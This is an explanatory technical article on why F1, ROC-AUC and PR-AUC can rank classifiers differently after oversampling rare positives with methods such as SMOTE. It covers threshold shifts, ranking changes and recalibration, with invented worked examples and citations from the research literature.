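# Why ROC-AUC, PR-AUC and F1 disagree when oversampling trades precision for recall

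## Rare positives, thresholds and three scores that disagree

Binary classification sorts cases into two groups, such as fraudulent and honest payments, or malignant and benign tumours. A classifier learns to do this from training data, which consists of past cases whose true group is already known. Cases of the class the classifier is meant to detect are positives, and all others are negatives. The share of positives in a population or dataset is its prevalence, which is very low in many applications. Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues (2002), in *SMOTE*, put the usual imbalance in fraud detection at around 100 to 1 and cited reports of up to 100,000 to 1 in other applications.

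Classifiers tend to miss rare positives. They are usually trained to make few errors overall, and they can do that by favouring the larger class, as Guéneau, Celisse and Delange (2026) note in *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification*. Oversampling, a common remedy, adds copies of rare-class cases or synthetic ones to the training data. *When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail* (2026) describes SMOTE as the most widely used method of this kind. SMOTE creates a synthetic positive at a random point on the line between a real positive and one of its nearest positive neighbours.

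After oversampling, a classifier usually finds more of the positives but also raises more false alarms. It can be hard to tell whether the classifier has improved, because three common metrics, F1, ROC-AUC and PR-AUC, can move in opposite directions. Aich, Murshed and colleagues (2025) saw this in *CopulaSMOTE*, which used a US health survey of 253,680 people. With one of their classifiers, a new method of generating synthetic diabetic cases gave a much higher F1 than SMOTE but a lower ROC-AUC and PR-AUC.

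### From a score to a decision

Most classifiers give each case a score, often a number between 0 and 1 that represents the probability that the case is positive. Sorting the cases from highest to lowest score gives a ranking. To get a yes or no for each case, the software applies a threshold and flags every case that scores at or above it.

*Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a page in Google's machine-learning course, illustrates this with a spam filter that scores one email 0.99 and another 0.51. Both go to the spam folder at a threshold of 0.5, but only the first does at 0.95. Changing the threshold doesn't change the scores or their order.

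The documentation of scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, separates estimating a probability, such as the chance of rain, from deciding what to do about it, such as whether to take an umbrella. Even so, the library's classifiers have a built-in cut-off of 0.5, which scikit-learn's *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction* calls far from ideal for most uses. Its example is a model that helps doctors detect tumours. Missing a cancer is much worse than ordering an extra diagnostic test, so the doctors have reason to flag patients whose estimated probability is well below 0.5.

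Rare positives are another reason to distrust a threshold of 0.5. If one email in 10,000 is spam, a well-calibrated filter needs very strong evidence to assign a spam probability above 0.5. Many spam messages will score far higher than ordinary mail but still fall below the threshold, so the filter may rank messages very well and flag almost none.

### Four outcomes and the rates built on them

Once a threshold has split the cases into flagged and unflagged, there are four possible outcomes, and a table of their counts is a confusion matrix. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, work through a real one. ADNEX is a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. In a study of 894 women, with the threshold at 10%, its results were these:

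| | Malignant | Benign |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 414 true positives | 164 false positives |
| Not flagged | 20 false negatives | 296 true negatives |

Recall is the share of positives that the model flags, TP / (TP + FN). Here it is 414 out of 434, or about 95%. It is also called the true positive rate or, in medical papers, sensitivity. The false positive rate is the share of negatives that the model flags, FP / (FP + TN), which is 164 out of 460, or 36%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are positive, TP / (TP + FP), which is 414 out of 578, or 72%. As the threshold falls, recall can only rise or stay the same, while precision usually drops, which is why Google describes the two as often moving in opposite directions.

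Recall and the false positive rate each come from a single column of the table, so they do not depend on the ratio of positives to negatives. Precision combines both columns, so it depends heavily on prevalence. In the ADNEX study, 49% of the tumours were malignant. If the model kept the same recall and false positive rate in a population where only 1% were malignant, then among 1,000 women it would flag nine or ten of the ten with a malignant tumour and about 353 of the other 990. Precision would fall from 72% to under 3%. This is only arithmetic, since in practice the two rates may also differ between populations. Guéneau and colleagues prove that, with a fixed classifier and threshold, fewer positives in the population means a larger share of false alarms among the flagged cases.

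Accuracy, the most familiar metric, is the share of all cases that the classifier labels correctly. It is nearly useless when positives are rare, because true negatives are easy to get right and so numerous that they dominate the total. Chawla and colleagues give the example of mammogram images in which 98% of the pixels are normal and 2% abnormal. A program that labels every pixel normal has an accuracy of 98% but detects no abnormalities.

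F1, ROC-AUC and PR-AUC are all attempts to do better than that. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall at one threshold, an average that stays low if either is low. ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores above a randomly chosen negative. It is also the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold. PR-AUC is the area under the curve of precision against recall, usually computed as average precision.

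ROC-AUC and PR-AUC depend only on how the scores rank the cases. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately absurd example that divides every ADNEX probability by 100. Even a woman at extremely high risk then falls below the 10% threshold, so nobody would be advised to have the more extensive operation. Both areas stay the same because the order of the women hasn't changed, but F1 at the 10% threshold would fall to zero.

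### A thousand cases and two models

In an invented example of the disagreement, 10 of 1,000 cases are positive, a prevalence of 1%. Models A and B are the same kind of classifier, but A was trained on the original data and B on an oversampled version. Both score the same 1,000 cases, none of which are synthetic or were used in training. The table lists the ranks of the ten positives under each model, where rank 1 is the highest score.

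| | Ranks of the ten positives | Cases flagged at the default threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 | top 3 |
| Model B | 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 12, 20, 30, 50, 90 | top 12 |

At the default threshold of 0.5, model A flags three cases, all of them positive, for a precision of 100% and a recall of 30%. Model B flags twelve cases, six of them positive, for a precision of 50% and a recall of 60%. Model B finds twice as many positives but raises six false alarms where model A raises none, which is the trade people typically see after oversampling. Accuracy doesn't help in judging this trade. Model A gets 99.3% of the cases right and model B 99.0%, and a program that flagged no cases would also get 99.0%.

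The other metrics come out as follows.

| Metric | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 at the default threshold | 0.46 | 0.55 | B |
| ROC-AUC | 0.973 | 0.981 | B |
| PR-AUC | 0.633 | 0.318 | A |
| F1 at each model's best threshold | 0.67 | 0.55 | A |

Two of the four comparisons favour B and two favour A, and all the calculations are correct. ROC-AUC and PR-AUC disagree even though both are computed from the same pair of rankings, and F1 favours A or B depending on who chose the threshold. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows that ROC-AUC counts every ranking mistake equally while PR-AUC gives more weight to mistakes near the top of the list, which is why the two areas can disagree.

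The example exaggerates the change in PR-AUC, which falls by half between A and B. *Synthetic minority data is redundant or invalid* (Hassanat, Tarawneh and Altarawneh, 2026) reports tests of 91 oversampling methods in which the typical change in either ROC-AUC or PR-AUC was close to zero. The example also has only ten positives, so flagging one more or one fewer of them moves recall by ten percentage points. A test set of that size is too small for choosing between two real models.

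### Threshold shift and ranking change

Oversampling can alter a classifier's results in two quite different ways, and most of the confusion over the metrics comes from running them together.

A threshold shift changes which cases a classifier flags but not how it ranks them. The simplest way to produce one is to change the threshold directly. In an example from scikit-learn, a model for an insurance company flags cases above 0.5 by default, and tuning lowers that cut-off to about 0.02. The model then flags more cases, but its scores for the cases stay the same, so the ROC and precision-recall curves do too.

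Raising all the scores while keeping the threshold at 0.5 has the same effect as lowering the threshold on the old scores. Let *s* be a case's old score and *g*(*s*) its new one, where *g* is strictly increasing, and let *t* be the old score that *g* maps to exactly 0.5. Then *g*(*s*) ≥ 0.5 exactly when *s* ≥ *t*, so the old model with its threshold set to *t* flags the same cases as the new model at 0.5. ROC-AUC, PR-AUC and the best F1 over all thresholds stay the same under this transformation, and only metrics that depend on a fixed threshold can change.

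A ranking change alters the order of the cases, so at least one case that used to score above another now scores below it. Moving the threshold can't undo this, because it only makes the flagged part of the list longer or shorter. A ranking change can improve the order, worsen it, or, as with models A and B, improve one part of the list and worsen another.

In theory, oversampling can shift the scores without changing how cases are ranked, or it can change the ranking too. Guéneau and colleagues prove that for an ideal classifier, one whose scores are the true probabilities, changing the proportion of positives in the training data raises or lowers every score but keeps the cases in the same order. Adding synthetic positives in selected regions changes where positives appear to lie, so the ranking may change as well. Hassanat and colleagues similarly divide the effect of synthetic positives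 into a constant shift, which could be achieved by moving the threshold instead, and a distortion that varies from case to case and disappears only if the synthetic positives follow the same distribution as the real ones.

With real classifiers, even plain copies of positives can have side effects. Chawla and colleagues observed that copying led decision trees, which classify cases through a sequence of yes-or-no splits, to draw small and very specific regions around the copied cases. This is a form of overfitting, and it was part of their reason for making synthetic cases. A method that adds no new points may therefore still do more than shift the threshold, and one has to compare the rankings to find out. Hassanat and colleagues treat "a gain in F1 with flat AUCs" as the sign of a moved threshold. That is a sensible first reading, but a ranking can also improve in one place and deteriorate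 in another with little net effect on the area under a curve.

Models A and B differ in both ways. If A's threshold is lowered until it flags twelve cases, as B does, it finds the positives at ranks 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10. It then has six positives and six false alarms, the same as B. A lower threshold would therefore have given A the F1 that put B ahead at the default threshold, without any oversampling.

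The remaining differences are in the rankings, and changing the threshold cannot remove them. An investigator with time to check only five cases would find five positives with model A and none with model B. An investigator who had to find all ten positives would need to check 160 cases with A and 90 with B.

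## What oversampling does to a classifier's scores

Adding positives to the training data raises the odds that a classifier assigns to a case. These odds are the probability that the case is positive divided by the probability that it is negative, so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.25 and a probability of 50% means odds of 1. If every case's odds rise by the same factor, the cases keep their order and oversampling has the same effect as shifting the threshold. If some odds rise by a larger factor than others, the order can change.

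### Copies, synthetic positives and class weights

Random oversampling adds copies of real positives, drawn at random with replacement, to the training data until the rare class is as large as the user wants. If 1,393 of 10,000 training cases are positive, matching the 8,607 negatives takes 7,214 copies. The training data then hold 6.18 times as many positives as before.

SMOTE makes new points instead. Sakho, Malherbe and Scornet (2024), in *Do we need rebalancing strategies?*, break the procedure into these steps:

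1. Pick a real positive at random.
2. Find its *k* nearest neighbours among the other real positives, where *k* is usually 5.
3. Pick one of those neighbours at random.
4. Draw a random number between 0 and 1.
5. Move that fraction of the way from the first positive to the neighbour, and add a new positive there.

If the first positive is a patient aged 50 with a body mass index of 30, the neighbour is 60 with an index of 34, and the random number is 0.25, the synthetic patient is 52.5 years old with an index of 31. The original version by Chawla and colleagues goes through the positives in turn, so oversampling by 200% creates two synthetic points for each, one towards each of two different neighbours.

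SMOTE does not use the real negatives in any of these steps. A line between two positives can therefore cross a region where nearly all real cases are negative, and SMOTE will still label a point there positive. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) examines 37 methods built on the same rule. Each changes one or more of six choices: which positives to start from, how many points to make from each, which neighbour to use, where to put the point, what to delete afterwards and when in training to run the procedure.

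Class weighting has the same aim as oversampling but adds no data. Most classifiers train by minimising a penalty summed over all training cases, and class weighting multiplies each positive's contribution, here by 6.18. A positive with a weight of six adds exactly as much to the total as six identical copies. In practice the two methods differ slightly, because random copying duplicates some positives more often than others and some training rules use row counts rather than weights.

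### When all the odds rise by the same factor

Let *p* be the prevalence in the original training data. For a case with features *x*, let *f*(*x*) be the density of real positives, meaning how common such cases are among the positives, and let *h*(*x*) be the density of negatives. Bayes' rule then gives the odds:

odds(*x*) = *p* *f*(*x*) / ((1 − *p*) *h*(*x*))

Suppose oversampling makes positives *c* times as numerous, and the added positives follow the same distribution as the real ones. The top of the fraction becomes *c* *p* *f*(*x*) and the bottom stays the same, so every case's odds are multiplied by *c*. Since *c* doesn't depend on *x*, the order of the cases can't change.

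Balancing the classes requires *c* = (1 − *p*)/*p*, which is 6.18 in the example. A threshold of 0.5 on the new scores means odds of 1, which correspond to original odds of 1/6.18, or 0.162, and an original probability of 13.9%, which is the prevalence. For any dataset in this ideal case, flagging everything above 0.5 after balancing is the same as flagging everything above the prevalence without balancing.

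| Original probability | Probability after balancing |
|---|---|
| 1% | 6% |
| 5% | 25% |
| 13.9% | 50% |
| 30% | 73% |
| 50% | 86% |
| 80% | 96% |

Anyone who reads the new scores as probabilities will greatly overestimate the risk. The cases rank in the same order in both columns, so ROC-AUC and PR-AUC don't change. F1 at a threshold of 0.5 can change a lot, because the classifier now also flags every case whose original probability was between 13.9% and 50%.

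Epidemiologists have used this result for decades. In case-control studies, they often recruit equal numbers of people with and without a disease, however rare it is, and then correct for the artificial balance. *Local case-control sampling* (Fithian and Hastie, 2013) derives the correction in log-odds, where multiplying the odds by a factor becomes adding a constant, here log 6.18, or 1.82. Logistic regression computes the log-odds as a weighted sum of the features plus an intercept, so if the model has the right form, only the intercept needs adjusting.

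Randomly copying positives and randomly discarding negatives both change the proportions of the two classes but, apart from chance variation, leave the distribution within each class unchanged. In *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction and their consequences* (2024), Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues prove how such resampling changes the probability that a medical risk model targets, and they use the result to convert the scores back to probabilities for the original population. In the example, this means dividing the odds by 6.18, which turns 73% back into 30%.

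The proof is about the probabilities a model is meant to estimate, but a model fitted to limited data may not estimate them accurately. Piccininni and colleagues therefore also ran simulations with two kinds of artificial data and analysed patients from the International Stroke Trial, using logistic regression and tree-based models. The resampled models' scores were very poorly calibrated before correction. The correction generally improved calibration and left ROC-AUC the same. They conclude that random resampling does not generally improve ROC-AUC, as expected if it only multiplies the odds by a constant. The argument doesn't apply to SMOTE, whose synthetic points can change the distribution of positives as well as their number.

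### When synthetic positives land in the wrong places

Hassanat and colleagues derive a more general formula, which covers synthetic positives of any kind. Let *g*(*x*) be the density of the synthetic positives and *w* their number as a share of the original data, so that *w*/*p* is the number of synthetic positives per real one. The top of the fraction for the odds is now *p* *f*(*x*) + *w* *g*(*x*). Dividing this by its old value, *p* *f*(*x*), gives the factor by which the odds grow:

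new odds = old odds × (1 + (*w*/*p*) × *g*(*x*)/*f*(*x*))

The ratio *g*/*f* is how common a kind of case is among the synthetic positives divided by how common it is among the real ones. The factor is constant only if this ratio is 1 everywhere, and the factor is then 1 + *w*/*p*, which is again 6.18.

If the factor differs between two cases, it can reverse their order. The table shows an invented pair, again with 5.18 synthetic positives per real one.

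| | Original odds | *g*/*f* | Factor | New odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case X | 1.5 (60%) | 0.5 | 3.6 | 5.4 (84%) |
| Case Y | 0.5 (33%) | 3 | 16.5 | 8.3 (89%) |

Case X lies where the oversampling method placed relatively few points, and case Y lies where it placed many. X is much more likely to be positive, but it scores lower than Y after oversampling, so any threshold on the new scores that flags X also flags Y. This reversal depends on the amount of oversampling. With one synthetic positive per real one, X would have odds of 2.25 and Y would have odds of 2, so X would still rank higher. Their odds are equal at 1.33 synthetic positives per real one, and Y ranks higher beyond that ratio.

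With SMOTE, how much *g* differs from *f* depends on the number of real positives and the number of features. Sakho and colleagues prove that, with *k* fixed at 5, the distribution of SMOTE's points approaches the true distribution of positives as the number of real positives grows. *Theoretical Convergence of SMOTE-Generated Samples* (2026) proves a similar result and finds that convergence is faster with *k* = 1. The distributions converge because the neighbours get so close together that each synthetic point nearly duplicates the positive it started from. So in a large enough sample, SMOTE comes close to random copying, and a constant factor is a fair approximation.

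With many features, it can be impractical to collect enough real positives for the synthetic points to be near-copies of them. Sakho and colleagues show that the typical distance between a synthetic point and its starting point is of the order of (*k*/*n*)^(1/*d*), where *n* is the number of real positives and *d* the number of features. With *k* = 5 and 1,000 real positives, this expression is 0.07 for two features and 0.77 for twenty. It gives only an order of magnitude, but with twenty features the synthetic points are clearly no longer near-copies.

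Interpolation also pulls points inwards. A point between two positives can't lie outside the region the positives span, and Sakho and colleagues prove that SMOTE's density falls to zero at the edge of that region even if real positives are common there. The affected strip is thin with the default *k* and many positives. The pull is stronger when there are many features. Blagus and Lusa showed in 2013 (reviewed by Intharah and colleagues) that in this case SMOTE leaves the average positive where it was but reduces the variation around it. If the two parents were drawn independently, placing a point at random between them would cut the variance by a third.

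Suppose there is one feature, the real positives follow a bell curve, and the synthetic ones follow a bell curve with the same centre and two thirds of the variance. Then *g*/*f* is 1.22 at the centre, 0.45 two standard deviations out and 0.13 three standard deviations out. With 5.18 synthetic positives per real one, the odds at these places grow by factors of 7.3, 3.3 and 1.7. The odds therefore increase most for typical positives and least for extreme ones, some of which may be the most obvious positives.

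In *Classification Imbalance as Transfer Learning*, Xia and Klusowski (2026) treat the gap between the estimated and true distributions of positives as a term that adds to a classifier's error. They prove that this term is larger for SMOTE than for random copying when the number of features is moderately high, and they expect copying to perform better in general. Some variants of SMOTE, such as Borderline SMOTE and ADASYN, widen the gap on purpose by concentrating their points near the border of the rare class, where a classifier has the most trouble. The formula implies that this will change the scores unevenly, but we can't tell from it whether a real classifier will rank better.

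### How copies and class weights can also change the ranking

Both formulas describe an ideal classifier that can fit any pattern and has unlimited data. For a real classifier, multiplying the odds in the training data by a constant does not necessarily multiply its scores by that constant.

One reason is that the model may be too simple for the pattern in the data. Fithian and Hastie illustrate this with an invented disease. Half the population eats oatmeal and a tenth has a family history of the disease. Oatmeal raises the risk for people with a family history and lowers it for everyone else, but a logistic regression with a single coefficient for oatmeal can't represent both effects. The coefficient is 1.4 when the model is fitted to the whole population and −0.83 when it is fitted to equal numbers of sick and healthy people, so oatmeal appears to raise the risk in the first case and lower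 it in the second.

Balancing raised every group's log-odds by the same 3.8, so a more flexible model would have kept its ranking. The simple model's ranking changed because people without a family history began to influence the fit. Their risk had been too small to do so before, but among those who avoid oatmeal, balancing raised it from 0.7% to 24%. As a result, the refitted model ranks oatmeal eaters with a family history, the group at highest risk, below those with a family history who avoid it. Fithian and Hastie balanced the classes by discarding healthy people, but in a very large sample, copying sick people's records or giving them more weight would have the same effect.

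They also point out that logistic regression prioritizes fitting cases whose probability is near 50%. After balancing, these are the cases whose original probability was near the prevalence, which was 13.9% in the earlier example. A model that can't fit well everywhere may therefore get better at ranking moderately likely positives and worse at ranking the most likely ones, which is how Models A and B differed.

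Decision trees have the opposite problem, since they are flexible enough to overfit the copies. If each group in a tree must contain at least five training rows, a lone positive surrounded by negatives can't have its own group, but six copies of it can, and any new case that falls into that group will score close to 100%. Chawla and colleagues trained trees on mammogram data with about 9,831 negatives and 233 positives, enlarging the rare class by 100% to 500%. At the higher amounts, the trees trained on copies were much larger than those trained with SMOTE and recognised positives less well.

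A shortage of real positives makes all these problems worse, because copying and interpolation only reuse the cases already in the data. One dataset analysed in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026) has 34 positives among 2,417 cases. Balancing it gives each positive the weight of 70 negatives, even if that positive is mislabelled or unusual, so a few records can determine much of the ranking. Running SMOTE again with a different random seed also produces different synthetic points and possibly a different ranking.

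### Learning to recognise synthetic patients

After heavy oversampling, most of the positives in the training data are synthetic. If they differ systematically from real cases, a classifier can do well in training by learning that difference, which doesn't help it classify real cases.

Boudegzdame, Sedki and colleagues (2024), in *SMOTE: Are We Learning to Classify or to Detect Synthetic Data?*, began to suspect this while trying to predict haemorrhage from patients' prescriptions. Their data came from MIMIC, a database of more than 40,000 intensive-care patients in the United States, and 3.47% of the cases were positive. Each drug code had its own column, set to 1 if the patient took the drug and 0 otherwise. After oversampling, their neural network reached an F1 of 0.90 in training and did well on validation data that had also been oversampled, but it did poorly on the original data.

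To test their suspicion, they left out the negatives and trained a network with two hidden layers, of 30 and 20 units, to tell real positives from synthetic ones. They repeated the test with SMOTE and three related methods.

| Method | F1 for detecting synthetic cases | ROC-AUC | Mean drug codes per synthetic patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMOTE | 0.92 | 0.97 | 20.1 |
| Borderline SMOTE | 0.93 | 0.97 | 21.1 |
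| SMOTEN | 0.97 | 0.99 | 20.8 |
| ADASYN | 0.92 | 0.97 | 19.5 |

The real positives had 34.8 drug codes on average, so the number of drugs was probably a strong clue by itself. Interpolation alone should leave that average roughly unchanged. However, Boudegzdame and colleagues report that the synthetic records kept the format of the real ones, which for these columns means 0s and 1s. The software may have rounded fractions down, leaving each synthetic patient with only the drugs shared by the two real patients it was built from. Boudegzdame and colleagues also suggest that synthetic patients may have combinations that doctors would never prescribe, such as two drugs with the same effect, but they didn't measure how often this happened.

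The experiment showed that the synthetic patients were easy to recognise. It doesn't prove that the haemorrhage model relied on this, although the model's poor results on the original data are what one would expect if it did. The paper also describes the test data inconsistently, both as half synthetic and as about 95% synthetic. The proportion affects F1 but not ROC-AUC, and ROC-AUC values of 0.97 and above are very high.

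If the synthetic points resemble no real patient, *g* is zero wherever real patients are found. The factor in the general formula is then 1 for real patients, so an ideal classifier would score them as though no oversampling had taken place. A network trained on limited data won't separate synthetic points from real patients so cleanly, and its scores for real patients may change in ways that are hard to predict.

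### What a new threshold or recalibration can undo

Recalibration changes the scores themselves, rather than the threshold, so that they better match the rates at which positives occur. If the factor by which oversampling multiplied the odds is known, one can divide the odds by it. Otherwise, one can use real cases held back from training to estimate a conversion from old scores to new ones. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve, and isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases. Neither method can reverse the order of two cases, but isotonic regression may give them the same score.

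| Effect of oversampling | New threshold | Dividing the odds by the known factor | Recalibrating on held-back cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| All odds grow by the same factor | Can restore the original decisions | Restores the probabilities | Can restore the probabilities |
| Scores change unevenly but keep their order | Can restore the original decisions | Not enough | Can restore the probabilities |
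| Cases change places | Can't restore the order | Can't restore the order | Can restore average agreement, not the order |

Evidence suggests that oversampling often does more than multiply the odds by a constant. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (2022) reports that logistic regression models trained on rebalanced data overestimated risk and had a worse calibration slope, which measures whether predictions are too spread out or too close together. A constant factor would not change the slope. Hassanat and colleagues gave each of 386 logistic regression models trained on oversampled data the best possible constant correction, and 86% of them remained worse calibrated than a model trained without oversampling. Removing the known factor from class-weighted models returned their calibration to the original level. These results rule out a purely constant factor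 for most of the oversampled models, but they don't show that the ranking of cases changed, since scores can shift by uneven amounts and stay in the same order.

Liu compared two of the repairs on gradient boosting, a method that adds up many small decision trees. Liu measured expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed rates. Across five datasets, the error with SMOTE was 0.090. Dividing by the known factor left it at 0.096, while isotonic regression cut it to 0.026. Liu hypothesizes that division didn't help because SMOTE changes the distribution of positives, not just their number. However, gradient boosting had an error of 0.082 without any oversampling. This weakens the comparison, because most of the error that isotonic regression removed was there before SMOTE.

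Results on one of the five datasets, made up of census records, suggest another explanation. Dividing the odds by the known factor of 3.2 raised the error on this dataset from 0.035 to 0.082. Copying had raised the error from 0.022 to 0.050, averaged over gradient boosting and random forests, but SMOTE had raised it only to 0.024. Most of the 97 features are yes-or-no columns, in which SMOTE can produce fractions that no real record contains. If the trees used those fractions to tell synthetic points from real ones, the scores of real people would hardly have risen, and dividing their odds by 3.2 would make the scores far too low. Liu did not test this possibility.

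Recalibrated scores can be correct on average even when oversampling has damaged their ranking. Case X had original odds of 1.5 and ended at 5.4. A case with original odds of 0.5 and a *g*/*f* of 1.89 would also end at 5.4. Recalibration uses only the score, so it must give both cases the same probability, although one is 60% likely to be positive and the other 33%. With equal numbers of each kind, the best shared probability is 47%, which is correct only on average. Hassanat and colleagues prove that no conversion based on the score alone can avoid this.

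*The Harms of Class Imbalance Corrections for Machine Learning Based Prediction Models* (Carriero, Luijken and colleagues, 2025) found in simulations that recalibration could not always correct the overestimated risks caused by resampling. *Tipping the Balance* (2026), a study of clinical prediction tasks, recommends training on the original data whenever possible and adjusting the threshold to get the desired recall. For models already trained on resampled data, it advises checking calibration on independent data and recalibrating before clinical use.

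## How ROC-AUC and PR-AUC count a ranking error

ROC-AUC and PR-AUC depend only on how a model ranks the cases, and neither a new threshold nor recalibration can correct a bad ranking. Calculating both areas by hand for models A and B shows why B scores higher on one and A on the other.

### ROC-AUC as a count of misordered pairs

An ROC curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold moves down the ranked list, one case at a time. It starts in the bottom left corner, with no cases flagged. The curve goes up a step when the threshold passes a positive and right a step when it passes a negative. Models A and B ranked 10 positives and 990 negatives, so each step up is 1/10 and each step right is 1/990. The curve for a perfect ranking would go straight up to the top left corner and then straight across.

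The area under this staircase is a count of pairs. Every positive forms a pair with every negative, which makes 9,900 pairs here, and a pair is misordered if the negative ranks above the positive. On the graph, each misordered pair is a small rectangle above the curve, 1/10 high and 1/990 wide. The area below the curve is therefore:

ROC-AUC = 1 − (misordered pairs) / (all pairs)

If the *k*-th positive from the top has rank *r*, then *r* − *k* negatives rank above it. Model A's first five positives have no negatives above them, and the other five have 4, 13, 32, 71 and 150. These add up to 270 misordered pairs, or 2.7% of the total, so Model A's ROC-AUC is 0.973. Model B has 187 misordered pairs, or 1.9%, so its ROC-AUC is 0.981.

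Davis and Goadrich (2006), in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves*, point out that ROC-AUC equals the Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney statistic, which statisticians knew before it was used in machine learning. It measures how consistently one group scores above another. When a positive and a negative have the same score, the pair usually counts as half right.

*Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (Prati and Johari, 2026) shows that, without ties, ROC-AUC depends on the ranking only through the mean rank of the positives, which makes it quicker to calculate. The mean is 32.5 for model A and 24.2 for model B, so B has the higher ROC-AUC. A single extreme rank can change the mean a lot. Model A's lowest-ranked positive, at rank 160, accounts for 150 of its 270 misordered pairs, more than the other nine positives combined.

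### PR-AUC as an average of precisions

A precision-recall curve also comes from moving the threshold down the same list. When the threshold passes a negative, recall stays where it is and precision drops. When it passes a positive, recall rises by 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of positives, and precision rises too unless it is already 100%.

Average precision multiplies each rise in recall by the precision at that point and adds up the results. This is the definition in scikit-learn's *average_precision_score*. Since every positive contributes the same rise of 1/*n*, the formula simplifies to a plain mean. At the *k*-th positive, with rank *r*, the classifier has flagged *r* cases and *k* of them are positive, so precision is *k*/*r*:

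PR-AUC = the mean of *k*/*r* over the positives

In an example from the scikit-learn documentation, two of the four cases are positive, and they rank first and third. Precision is 1/1 at the first positive and 2/3 at the second, so average precision is 0.83. One of the four positive-negative pairs is misordered, so ROC-AUC is 0.75.

Here is the same calculation for models A and B.

| Positive | Rank in A | Negatives above it | Precision | Rank in B | Negatives above it | Precision |
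|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 6 | 5 | 0.17 |
| 2nd | 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 7 | 5 | 0.29 |
| 3rd | 3 | 0 | 1.00 | 8 | 5 | 0.38 |
| 4th | 4 | 0 | 1.00 | 9 | 5 | 0.44 |
| 5th | 5 | 0 | 1.00 | 10 | 5 | 0.50 |
| 6th | 10 | 4 | 0.60 | 12 | 6 | 0.50 |
| 7th | 20 | 13 | 0.35 | 20 | 13 | 0.35 |
| 8th | 40 | 32 | 0.20 | 30 | 22 | 0.27 |
| 9th | 80 | 71 | 0.11 | 50 | 41 | 0.18 |
| 10th | 160 | 150 | 0.06 | 90 | 80 | 0.11 |
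| **Total or mean** | | **270** | **0.633** | | **187** | **0.318** |

ROC-AUC and PR-AUC have different chance levels. Su, Yuan and Zhu (2013) show in *Threshold-free Evaluation of Medical Tests for Classification and Prediction* that a random ranking has an expected ROC-AUC of 0.5 at any prevalence, while its average precision is roughly the prevalence, which is 0.01 in the example. Model B's PR-AUC of 0.318 is therefore about thirty times the chance level, even though it looks poor next to its ROC-AUC of 0.981.

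Some software computes the area under the precision-recall curve by joining its points with straight lines, which can inflate the result. Davis and Goadrich illustrate the error with a dataset of 20 positives and 2,000 negatives. At one threshold, the classifier flags 5 positives and 5 negatives, for a precision of 0.50. At a lower threshold, it flags 10 positives and 30 negatives, for a precision of 0.25. Between the two, each extra positive brings five extra negatives on average. When 7 positives are flagged, 15 negatives are too, so precision is 0.32, but the straight line gives 0.40. The error can be much larger when the points are far apart. In another of their examples, straight lines give an area of 0.50 where the correct value is 0.031. Average precision avoids the problem because it doesn't draw lines between the points.

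### When a fall in PR-AUC means a changed ranking

ROC-AUC and PR-AUC are calculated from ranks and counts, not scores, so a threshold shift alone can't lower PR-AUC. If PR-AUC falls after oversampling and both classifiers scored the same test cases, the ranking of those cases must have changed. Precision at the default threshold, however, can fall even if the ranking stays the same.

Rounding can invalidate this inference. Suppose two cases have original probabilities of 98% and 99%. If oversampling multiplies their odds by 6.18, the probabilities become 99.67% and 99.84%, and a file that keeps two decimals will record both as 1.00. The cases are now tied, although the classifier scored them differently. A single tie near the top of the list can matter. If the fifth positive in model A were tied with the negative just below it, PR-AUC would fall by 0.017 and ROC-AUC by 0.00005.

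Changing the test data is a more serious problem. Suppose someone also balances the test set by including each of the ten positives 99 times. The rankings don't change, and neither do the ROC-AUCs, because copying multiplies the number of misordered pairs and the total number of pairs by the same factor. But PR-AUC rises to 0.973 for model A and 0.971 for model B. With so many positives, the five false alarms at the top of B's list hardly lower its precision, and the gap between the models shrinks from 0.315 to 0.002. PR-AUC values are comparable only between test sets with the same prevalence, and an oversampled test set has a different prevalence from the data the classifier will be used on.

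### Why false alarms near the top cost so much precision

Five false alarms could do so much damage in the original test set because there were few true positives to set against them. Precision at any point on the curve depends on prevalence *p*, recall *R* and the false positive rate *F*:

precision = *p* *R* / (*p* *R* + (1 − *p*) *F*)

Among 10,000 cases at the 13.9% prevalence used earlier, 1,393 are positive and 8,607 are negative. At 10% recall, a classifier finds 139 of the positives. If its false positive rate is 0.7%, it also produces 60 false positives, and its precision is 0.70. If the false positive rate rises to 1.6% at the same recall, the number of false positives rises to 138 and precision falls to 0.50.

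Now suppose the threshold is much lower and the classifier has reached 90% recall with a false positive rate of 45%. It has found 1,254 positives and raised 3,873 false alarms. Another 78 false alarms increase the false positive rate by the same 0.9 percentage points as before, but precision falls only from 0.245 to 0.241.

| | Recall 10% | Recall 90% |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 139 | 1,254 |
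| False alarms before | 60 | 3,873 |
| False alarms after | 138 | 3,951 |
| Precision before | 0.70 | 0.245 |
| Precision after | 0.50 | 0.241 |

On an ROC curve, both changes move a point to the right by the same distance, and they cost the same area if they extend over the same range of recall. On a precision-recall curve, the loss at 10% recall is more than fifty times as large. Subtracting one precision from the other gives the exact relation:

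loss of precision = (negatives / positives) × (1 / recall) × precision before × precision after × rise in *F*

Recall is nine times lower at the top of the list, which makes the loss nine times larger. The rest of the difference comes from the product of the two precisions, which is about six times larger there.

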